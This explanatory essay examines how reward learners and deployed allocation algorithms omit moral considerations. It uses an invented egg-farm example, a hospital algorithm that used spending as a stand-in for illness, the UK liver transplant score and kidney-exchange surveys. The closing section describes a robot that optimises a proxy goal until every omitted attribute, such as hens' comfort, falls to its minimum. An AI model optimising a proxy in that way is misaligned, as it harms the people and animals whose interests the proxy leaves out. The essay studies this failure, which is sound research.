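# Moral considerations that a reward learner cannot represent

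## What does it mean for a reward learner to leave a moral consideration out?

Reward learning is a family of AI methods for inferring what people value from evidence such as their choices, so that a machine can act on those values. The designer supplies a range of possible goals rather than writing down a single one, and the system searches that range for the goal that best explains what people do. A reward learner leaves a moral consideration out when no goal in the range depends on it. For example, if a system for planning egg farms can weigh only eggs and money, no goal it could learn depends on the hens' suffering, and no amount of data on farmers' choices will change that.

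### Reward functions, features and the hypothesis class

A reward function gives each state of the world, action or outcome a number for how good it is. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by collecting reward, the designer normally writes this function by hand, which is harder than it sounds. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither was confident he could specify the right weights for these factors.

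It is easier to demonstrate what you want than to specify it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore infers a reward function from observed behaviour; Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Some people in AI safety have hoped to take the idea much further. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim of learning, from human behaviour, a function that captures what humans care about. This is attractive because machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of possibilities down to the correct one, but that only helps if the space contains the correct one.

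Abbeel and Ng keep the space manageable by assuming that the true reward has the form

R(s) = w · φ(s).

Here φ(s) is a list of features, which are measured quantities that describe the state s, and w is a list of weights. The dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second might record whether it is in the middle lane. The designer fixes the features beforehand, and the learner estimates only the weights. The hypothesis class is the set of reward functions the learner can output by choosing different weights.

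Now take an invented egg company whose planning system learns from the choices of its farm managers. The system has two features, output and cost. The managers choose between cages and an aviary, a barn in which hens move about freely, and the figures (in arbitrary units) are these:

| Plan | Output | Cost | Hen suffering | Output − cost | Output − cost − suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cages | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
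| Aviary | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The system has no column for suffering, so it cannot attribute the last ranking, in which the aviary wins, to concern for hens. Abbeel and Ng's algebra makes the point general. For a plan that unfolds over time, they add up each feature along the way, discounting later amounts, and call the expected totals μ. The value of the plan is then w · μ. Two plans with the same μ have the same value under every possible w, so if an aviary and a cage system yield the same eggs at the same cost, the company's system must rate them equal, whatever weights it has learned. Suffering affects the rating only as far as it changes the egg count, as when hens die and stop laying.

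A designer can try to avoid relying on a feature list by giving each state its own weight. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) notes that this makes it harmless to assume the features are known in environments with separate, countable states, but that in continuous environments the chosen features limit how good the learned reward can be. Even in the countable case, the hens benefit only if the states differ when they suffer. If the company's database has the same entry for a calm barn and a miserable one, their suffering is missing from the description of the world instead of the feature list. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls specifying the complete feature set challenging and often unrealistic as an engineering task, even without considering which features matter morally.

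### Why evidence cannot raise a probability of zero

Many reward learners do not pick a single function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping a probability distribution over reward functions and updating it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the prior, the probability of reward function R before any data. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would have made the observed choices D. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of R given those choices. For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir assume that people usually favor better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and α is the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. For a single choice between two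 plans, each plan's long-run value is its reward.

When α is 1, managers who follow the table's profit function, output minus cost, pick the aviary with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁶), about 12%. Managers who follow the suffering function, which also subtracts suffering, pick it with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), about 88%. Each aviary purchase therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the suffering function by about 7.4. Even if that function starts with a prior of only one in a million and the profit function has all the rest, it is slightly ahead after seven aviary purchases and has about 90% of the probability after eight.

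If a reward function has a prior of exactly zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero whatever the likelihood, so the posterior stays at zero however many purchases the learner observes. The calculation also doesn't fail in a way that might alert somebody. The exponential rule gives every choice a positive probability under every function, so P(D) is never zero and the update always returns an answer. In this class, the only functions that favour the aviary are ones that reward expense or penalise eggs.

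A learner can sometimes succeed despite giving the exact right weights zero probability. Philosophers debate Regularity, the norm that a credence (a degree of belief) in any logically consistent proposition should be above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a counterexample. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives zero credence to the coin being perfectly fair, yet she doesn't seem incoherent. A learner with a smooth prior over weights likewise gives zero probability to each exact pair, but it still learns well because probability concentrates around the right pair. The hens present a worse problem. If the weight on suffering is a third axis beside the weights on output and cost, the company's prior lies entirely on the plane where that third weight is zero. The whole region off the plane has zero probability,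 and Bayesian updating can only move probability around within the plane.

### Undetermined weights, blind spots and omitted features

A planning system that always recommends cages may do so for quite different reasons, and its recommendations will not reveal which.

The learner may have a suffering feature whose weight the data leave undetermined. If the company measures suffering, but every past choice was between plans that were equally bad for the hens, the suffering term cancels out of the likelihood and the posterior on its weight is the same as the prior. With a prior centred on zero, the learner favours cages. This problem is common in IRL. Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state example in which at least three kinds of reward function, each placing the high value on a different state, explain the same behaviour. Data on choices between plans that differ in welfare can fix the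 problem, and until then the wide posterior correctly reflects the uncertainty. The uncertainty can even be harmless for a time. In one of its tests, *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient* fixed the three features that the behaviour exercised least at badly wrong weights (1, 1 and 1, where the true ones were 8, 3 and 8) and lost almost nothing, which is reassuring as long as the system stays in situations where those features hardly matter.

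The system may also have the feature and plenty of informative data, but the managers may not care about suffering. They could have had aviaries for a trivial extra cost and chose cages every time. The posterior on the suffering weight then narrows around zero, and more choices by the same managers narrow it further. The inference succeeds, because the system has learned what its demonstrators (the people it learns from) value. Anyone who thinks hens matter will say the managers have a moral blind spot, but that is an objection to the managers' values, which better statistics would not change.

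If suffering is not one of the features, the reward learner has no weight for it, so the posterior can't show either confidence or uncertainty about how much suffering matters. More data change the weights on output and cost but don't add one for suffering. An engineer inspecting the posterior sees nothing wrong, because it has no entry for suffering.

These conditions can also occur together. If the company's engineers notice the omission and add a suffering feature, they still need choices in which welfare varied to estimate its weight. If the managers were indifferent to the hens' suffering, that weight will be near zero. Repairing the hypothesis class is therefore necessary for the hens to count, but far from sufficient.

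### Wrong about values or wrong about people

Misspecification means a false assumption built into the learner, and writers on IRL use the word for two different assumptions. One is that the hypothesis class contains the true reward, which may be false. The other is the behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies behavioural misspecification. A person has a true reward function R\*, some process g turns it into behaviour, and the learner interprets that behaviour as though a process f had produced it. The learner is misspecified if f and g differ. The paper still assumes that R\* is in the allowed set, an assumption called realizability. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), loosens this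 assumption slightly. If the true reward function is in a set of "likely" functions with probability 1 − δ, the guarantee holds with at least the same probability. But for someone certain that hen suffering matters, δ is 1 if no function in the set includes it, and the guarantee is empty.

A reward learner's errors about how people behave can be enough to mislead it about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum, describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted a walk. They also ran IRL on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes near-optimal choice assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows that she may overweight the present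 never assigns this a high probability. Both models could represent the true reward, which is how much finishing the task is worth to Alice.

On the farm, the two kinds of error are easy to confuse. A manager may keep cages because he doesn't know that his bank would finance an aviary. A system that assumes he knew will wrongly infer that he is indifferent to the hens. Another manager may pay for aviaries out of concern for the birds, and a system that scores only eggs and money will interpret his choices as expensive mistakes. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a physical example. A woman pushes a robot arm to keep it away from her body. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. Her push happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table. A better model of how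 people push might show that something was wrong, but it would not give the robot a way to represent what she wanted.

### Uncertainty about values, and unawareness of them

A Bayesian reward learner resembles a person with moral uncertainty, who is unsure which moral claims are true rather than unsure about ordinary facts. Such a person might give some credence to the view that only human interests count and some to the view that animals' interests count equally, and act with both in mind. The learner similarly spreads its probability over possible reward functions without settling on one, which can look like humility.

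Averaging over the reward functions in a class does not bring in a consideration that all of them leave out. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss, given the posterior, is the optimal policy for the average reward function. On the egg farm, every function in the class depends only on output and cost, so their average does too. Expected choiceworthiness, the corresponding rule for averaging over moral theories, has the same limit. Judging each plan by the worst score that any function in the class gives it does not help either, because none of those scores depends on the hens. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) notes that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct but do not check whether any of them is.

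The company's system has no variable for hen suffering, so it has no proposition about suffering to assign a probability to, not even zero. An outsider assigns the zero after placing the system's class inside a larger one. Regularity governs only the credences one has, so it offers no protection. One proposal reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is to read all credences as conditional on the possibilities considered so far. Someone who gives two theories relative weights of 1 and 2 has a credence of 1/3 in the first, given that one of the two is true. If she thinks of a new theory with relative weight x, that credence falls to 1/(3 + x), though the formula supplies neither the new theory nor x. On this reading, a system that is "90% sure" how to trade eggs against money is 90% sure assuming that eggs and money are the only considerations.

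Philosophers call this condition unawareness, or limited awareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision there and then, without further evidence or reflection. Their example is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She can be uncertain whether it will, with a credence of 0.9 that it does and 0.1 that it does not. But it has not occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants, so neither credence accounts for that possibility.

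Steele and Stefánsson take their agents' values as given and study gaps in their awareness of the facts. The egg company's position is worse because the gap is in its system's values. If the moth becomes a pest, the conservationist will be sorry, because she cares about pests, and the bad outcome will reveal what she had missed. A system that scores only eggs and money can fill a thousand barns with miserable hens and still receive the reward it predicted, so its reward won't reveal that anything was left out.

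Three things might substitute for the missing disappointment. A richer kind of evidence might let the system learn a suffering term that its designers never wrote. The managers' odd, expensive choices might at least let the system, or someone watching it, detect that a term is missing. If neither works, the system might hedge by acting in ways that limit the damage to whatever its designers forgot.

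## Where do deployed systems already make this choice?

Most algorithms that ration scarce help today use a statistical model to predict a target, such as next year's medical bill, from past records. A designer picks the target, and the system does not infer a reward function from behaviour. Picking the target has much the same effect as picking a hypothesis class, because anything outside the target can affect the ranking only by helping to predict it. Hospitals, transplant services and courts already use such systems, and the designers have often settled moral questions through what looked like technical decisions.

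### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Large American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing time and appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who would gain most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the tool's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' later health, which outside researchers almost never get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

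The software took in a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. Its makers deliberately left out race and trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The tool therefore had plenty of data on illness, but a diagnosis raised a patient's score only if it predicted spending. In the same way, suffering affects the egg company's ratings only when it changes the egg count. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, discrimination, and a long-standing distrust of medicine. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts spending accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient. At the 97th percentile of risk scores,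 Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

Checking the tool against its own target, spending, would not have exposed the problem, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

To estimate how many people the target had displaced, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

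| Target | Share of all spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by a few percentage points on the usual measures, and a developer could defend any of them. But the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

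Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest patients within each band of scores, 26.9%.

This result could arise without bad intentions. The programmes exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Ranking people by spending instead of sickness had become an industry convention. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it reproduced the finding on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The change relied on existing statistical techniques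 and data that were already available.

### A five-year horizon for donated livers

The British health service openly made its main moral choice about who gets a donated liver. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the service considered giving each liver to the sickest patient (need), to the patient who would live longest afterwards (utility), or to the patient who would gain the most extra life (benefit). It chose benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the system introduced in 2018 as aiming to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

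The moral choice that drew less notice was how far ahead to count. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as

TBS = M2 − M1,

where M2 is the patient's predicted five-year survival with a particular donor's liver, and M1 is the predicted five-year survival on the waiting list. For most adults, the highest score gets the offer.

In an invented example where prospects are unrealistically certain, a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a liver transplant and 35 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 32 extra years and the older patient 11. Within the five-year window, though, the younger patient gains 5 − 3 = 2 years and the older gains 5 − 1 = 4, so the older patient gets the liver. Both reach the five-year ceiling after a transplant, so their scores differ only because of how long each would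 live without one. The British Liver Trust notes that doctors expect everyone on the real list to live at least five years after a transplant. If they are right, a score meant to measure benefit comes close to ranking patients by need.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission by seven patient organisations, attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the health service set up the scheme. As a result, the scheme gives no weight to survival beyond five years. The submission also cites a modelling study in which some older patients, not yet ill enough to join the list, had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. Extending the horizon might not be enough to fix that. If the model overestimates how long younger people survive without a transplant, it has a factual error in addition to the error about what to count.

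They also complained that the score does not measure quality of life. An illness that ruins someone's life without shortening it adds nothing to the score. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa.

Younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to NHS figures reported by the BBC and relayed by TechInformed. The health service replied that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible, according to agediscrimination.info. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) supports this, finding that in the scheme's first two years deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not suffer. That is a serious defence, since a patient who waits five months longer and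 lives has lost less than one who dies waiting. But the scheme set out to improve those two measures, and neither shows what happens to patients in the decades after year five or what the waiting is like.

The service reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, backed several of the draft recommendations in its September response, *NLOS*. These included a score based on need that would take in quality of life and more clinical factors, an end to the use of age as an unadjusted variable, and a way for patients to appeal. A score based on need would leave out life after the transplant altogether rather than lengthen the horizon, so younger patients would have to gain through the other changes. The charity also accepted that nobody yet has a validated tool for measuring quality of life in this setting. Manas (2025), in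 *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. That may take a while, since the service had, according to PSC Support, left earlier agreed adjustments undone for more than five years.

Public pressure, including objections from doctors and families, has since changed the rules for hearts. On 2 December 2026 the same body announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Under the old rule, children came after adults in the queue for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and waited five times as long.

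### Asking the public what should count

Designers could ask people which features matter before building anything. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In existing exchanges, committees set the priorities, often in an opaque and ad hoc way. Under the American policy, priority depends partly on which hospital registered the pair.

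Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They set aside attributes that the existing system already used, and any that more people opposed than supported. The rest came out as follows:

| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
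| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Having dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Past crimes | 9 | 4 |
| Likely length and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| What the patient contributes to society | 7 | 3 |
| State of mind | 6 | 0 |

They kept the top three considerations, because support dropped sharply after that. This excluded the length and quality of life after surgery, which is what is at stake in the liver dispute. Hardly anyone opposed counting it, but it was left out because few people thought of it in the nine minutes that the survey took on average. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that an open question collects whatever comes to mind, and that their instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to name it.

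They then showed 289 other people pairs of imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs, and everyone judged all of them. From the answers the researchers estimated a score p for each profile, using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

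This is Ramachandran and Amir's exponential rule with p in place of e^(αQ), so the study is a small case of reward learning. It also omits a feature, because no profile mentioned children. Participants therefore could not express concern for a patient's dependents in any of their 8,092 choices, though people in the first survey had raised it 18 times.

Nobody had weighed two patients against three, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties between matchings with the same number of transplants. In 20 simulations of five years of exchanges, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But when the scores were used, young, healthy, light drinkers matched nearly twice as often as old, heavy drinkers who had had cancer. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. The researchers then replaced the scores, which ranged from 1 down to 0.003,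 with numbers between 1 and 0.993 in the same order, and the results barely changed. At least for breaking ties, the ranking mattered more than the exact weights, and it could reflect only the three attributes kept after the first survey.

People can also object to features that a system already uses. Some American judges deciding on bail consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of offending. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses. In one sample of 196 online workers, about 95% thought it fair to use the current charges, and nearly as many accepted the defendant's own criminal history. But 71% thought it unfair to use school records, and 67% objected to the criminal history of family and friends. A majority judged five of the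 ten unfair. None of the ten records race or gender, so anti-discrimination law does not restrict their use.

The respondents disagreed less about morals than one might expect. They rated each feature on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, reliable or private, and whether a person could choose to change it. A single statistical model could use a person's ratings to predict, with about 88% accuracy, whether that person would call the feature fair. The respondents disagreed mainly about the ratings, especially those about cause and effect. For example, two people may agree that it is unfair to penalise someone for something that does not lead to crime, but disagree about whether having friends with criminal records leads to crime. Better evidence could settle some of these disputes.

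A survey of this type can only remove features from a list, because nobody asks the respondents what is missing from it. Other studies also focus on which features are fair to use. According to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), respondents considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health status. The hospital software would have passed that test, since its makers had left race out, but the harm came from the target it was built to predict.

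### When is a simplification harmless?

Every model leaves things out, but so does every doctor or committee that would otherwise decide. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, which criticises the liver score, argues that predictive logic has recurring flaws when used to make decisions about people, and that institutions should often reject it. The hospital case gives only limited support for leaving the decision to doctors, because those who chose from the software's shortlist hardly changed its racial make-up. A post on the BMJ's blog defends algorithms by arguing that they force people to state their values and how much weight each one gets. That is true of the liver scheme's goal, which patients could read and dispute, but much less true of the hospital software, which presented a forecast of medical bills as a score for health risk.

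Simple algebra shows when leaving out a moral consideration changes a decision. Suppose that the full value of an option is its score on the features that a system counts, plus u × z, where z is an omitted quantity and u is its moral weight. If option A beats option B by d on the counted features, leaving out z changes the decision only when B's advantage on u × z is larger than d. On the egg farm, cages beat the aviary by 2 on the counted features, but the aviary's advantage from reduced suffering is 4, so the omission reverses the choice. If that advantage were only 1, the company would rightly choose cages either way, and the omission would be harmless in that decision.

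A model can fit well on average and still produce such reversals. Spending looked like a sensible target because it is highly correlated with health across patients. But where the two differed, the differences systematically lowered Black patients' scores, for the same reasons. Every model makes some scattered errors. When errors repeatedly affect the same people because of something the model does not count, the model has excluded a moral consideration, even if it predicts well overall.

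Exclusion can also be the right decision. Most of the people whom Freedman and colleagues surveyed thought that race should play no part in who gets a kidney. They set u to zero on purpose and could explain why. The liver score has given no weight to a transplant patient's sixth year since 2018, though nobody seems to have argued that the year is worthless. An omission that began as a gap in the data ought to end once the data are available, because there is no moral reason behind it for designers to defend or others to dispute.

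Applying the test requires measuring z with data other than the system's target. Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests and diagnoses, and liver patients could describe their years of waiting. The egg company keeps no record of suffering and hens cannot report it, so someone would have to observe them in the barns.

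## What does a learner conclude when the true reward lies outside its class?

As data accumulate, a reward learner that cannot represent suffering settles on whichever reward function in its hypothesis class best predicts the data, usually with growing confidence. On the egg farm, that function can be one that rewards the managers for spending money.

### The closest wrong answer

Statisticians measure how badly a candidate predicts by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. If g is the true distribution of the data and f is the candidate's prediction, the divergence is

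D(g‖f) = Σ g(x) log [g(x) / f(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible observations x. It is zero when f and g are the same and positive otherwise.

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows in a few lines why this quantity matters. Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) picks the candidate that makes the observed data most probable. With many independent observations, the average log-probability that a candidate gives the data approaches

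E[log f(X)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f),

where E is the average over g. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the winner is the candidate with the smallest divergence. The argument never assumes that g is in the class. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, set out conditions under which the estimate converges to a definite limit, and warned that the limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted.

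Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that a Bayesian learner's posterior also concentrates near the KL-closest candidates that the prior allows, even in very large classes, and they derived how fast this happens.

Suppose the managers mind suffering and so choose the aviary 88% of the time. The learner has two candidates: the profit function, which predicts 12%, and a function that rates every plan the same, which predicts 50%. Their divergences from the truth are 1.52 and 0.33 (in natural logarithms). After 20 typical choices, a learner that started with even odds assigns odds of more than 20 billion to one in favor of the second function, under which the managers care about neither eggs nor money.

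If the learner can put any weight on output and cost, it can fit the managers' choices perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. The aviary yields one unit less output than the cages and costs one unit more, so any function whose weight on cost exceeds its weight on output by 2 predicts exactly 88%. One such function has a weight of 1 on output and 3 on cost, which describes managers who value output and value spending money even more. Its KL divergence is zero because KL divergence compares only predictions of behaviour. It can't distinguish two reward functions that predict the same behaviour, however much they differ in the weight they give hens.

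When several candidates are equally close, the posterior may never settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior ends up inside a set that can contain more than one candidate, and gave an example in which it never converges within that set. Suppose the managers buy cages and aviaries equally often, and the learner has two candidates, one predicting 75% aviaries and the other 25%. Each aviary purchase triples the odds on the first candidate, and each cage purchase divides them by three. After 10,000 purchases, one type could easily lead by 100, which puts the odds at about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to one in favor of the candidate that predicts more of that type. Later purchases will eventually reverse the lead, and the learner will become just as sure of the other candidate.

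### Can better error bars help?

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that the model is right. White showed that standard statistical tests fail when it is wrong, and the Stanford notes derive a corrected margin of error, the sandwich estimator. Bayesian intervals have the same weakness. According to *Bayesian change-plane regression* (2026), when the model is wrong, these intervals are exactly calibrated only if two measures of the information in the data agree, as they do when the model is correct.

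The correction changes the width of the interval but leaves it centred on the closest candidate, which econometricians call the pseudo-true value. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) finds that a Bayesian would converge on that value only by continuing to assume that the misspecification is as small as possible, even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong. The paper concludes that this convergence is fragile and proposes intervals that reflect the uncertainty due to misspecification.

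Some false assumptions do little damage. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve assuming normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve when the errors have a different distribution. This works because the true curve is in the class and only the noise model is wrong. In reward learning, the reward function corresponds to the curve, so a class that leaves out suffering does not contain the function the learner is trying to recover.

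### Omitted-variable bias

Ratings make the size of the error easy to calculate. Suppose inspectors who care about hens score each barn, and their scores average

R = x − 2z,

where x is output and z is suffering. The learner records only x, so it fits wx and picks the w that minimises the mean squared error, E[(R − wx)²]. If the errors are normal with a fixed spread, this is also the KL-closest choice. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives E[x(R − wx)] = 0, and therefore

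w = E[xR] / E[x²] = 1 − 2 × E[xz] / E[x²].

The last ratio, δ, is the slope of the best line through the origin for predicting suffering from output. With true weights β on output and γ on suffering, the same steps give w = β + γδ. The term γδ is the omitted-variable bias, which is zero if suffering doesn't matter (γ = 0) or if the line is flat, so output doesn't help predict suffering (δ = 0).

If suffering averages 0.4x in the training barns, δ is 0.4 and the fitted weight is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. That is a sensible number for those barns. Each extra unit of output there comes with 0.4 units of suffering on average, so its net value really is 0.2. The trouble starts when the ratio changes:

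| Barns | Suffering per unit of output | True value per unit | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-welfare | 0.1 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Training | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Break-even | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Intensive | 0.9 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

Every unit produced in the intensive barns does harm, but the learner still recommends producing as much as possible there. Offered a high-welfare barn with an output of 9 and an intensive barn with an output of 10, it picks the intensive one, because it values the high-welfare barn at 1.8 and the intensive barn at 2.0. The true values are +7.2 for the high-welfare barn and −8 for the intensive one.

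Extra ratings from the training barns make the learner more confident that w is 0.2. If each barn produces about 10 units and scores scatter around the fitted line by about 2 points, the standard error of w is 0.02 after 100 ratings and 0.002 after 10,000. By then the true value in the intensive barns is 500 standard errors from the estimate. Ratings from a wider range of barns don't solve the problem. If half the ratings came from intensive barns of the same size, δ would be 0.65 and w would be −0.3, and the learner would recommend closing every barn, including the high-welfare ones.

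All these numbers depend on the inspectors caring about suffering. If they ignored it, their scores would average x and the fitted weight would be 1.

An omitted quantity can also reverse a ranking when nothing changes between training and use. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a case, adapted here to farms. Suppose aviaries score 1 point more than cages at every site, and sites in one region score 6 points more than sites elsewhere, regardless of housing. Three-quarters of the sites in the favoured region have cages, and three-quarters of those elsewhere have aviaries. Cages then average 4.5 points and aviaries 2.5. A learner with no feature for region can either predict those averages or use a function that scores aviaries 1 point above cages but ignores the regional bonus. The averages fit the scores better, so the learner ranks cages above aviaries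 everywhere. The paper shows that the learner's chance of choosing the correct ranking shrinks exponentially as the number of sampled sites grows. After 100 sites, it is below one in 5,000.

Training on differences between barns at the same site fixes this problem because the regional bonus cancels. Lee and colleagues prove that a learner trained this way almost always finds the correct ranking in their example. But hens' suffering differs between a cage and an aviary at the same site, so subtracting one score from the other does not cancel it.

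### Good predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans explain why a learner with badly wrong values can often go on making good predictions. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model on which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but a few mistakes about how the work leads to the goal would bring it below 99%. A learner that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong values. The error might become apparent only when a shortcut to the goal appeared and she took it.

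One objection is that the details of her work would reveal its purpose, so a model that understood the purpose would predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but would not rely on it. They point out that, historically, language models that treated text as a chain of words predicted the next word better than those built around grammatical trees, even though linguistic theory favoured trees.

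Steinhardt and Evans also describe a harder case, that of Bob, a long-term smoker. Bob would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his choices across a wide range of real and hypothetical situations. Yet he may smoke only because he is addicted, and an assistant that kept offering him cigarettes would be serving him badly. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that even unlimited data from random hypothetical situations would not lead standard IRL to his true values. They mention giving more weight to choices people make after careful reflection as a possible solution, but consider it hard to turn into a practical algorithm.

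In these examples the learner has a false model of how people act, whereas the egg company's system lacks a feature. Both can learn the wrong values because they are selected for predicting behaviour, and their values only have to be good enough for that. The reward function that treats the managers as liking to spend predicts their choices as well as the true one does, as long as they keep facing the same two plans. If the managers had to choose between two aviaries with equal output and cost, one of them kinder to the hens, the function would predict an even split, but the managers would mostly pick the kinder one. Whether anyone notices the error depends on whether such choices appear in the data.

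### What optimisation does to the things left out

In the table of barns, the learned weight did harm only after somebody moved production into intensive barns. A system that optimises its learned reward can cause that move itself. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a simple mathematical model.

A state of the world has L attributes, and a human's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them, so the hens are represented by their comfort rather than their suffering. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a fixed proxy goal that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy step by step towards its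 maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If the hens had any comfort left to lose, the process would not have converged, because the robot could still raise the proxy by reducing their comfort slightly and using the freed resources to produce more eggs.

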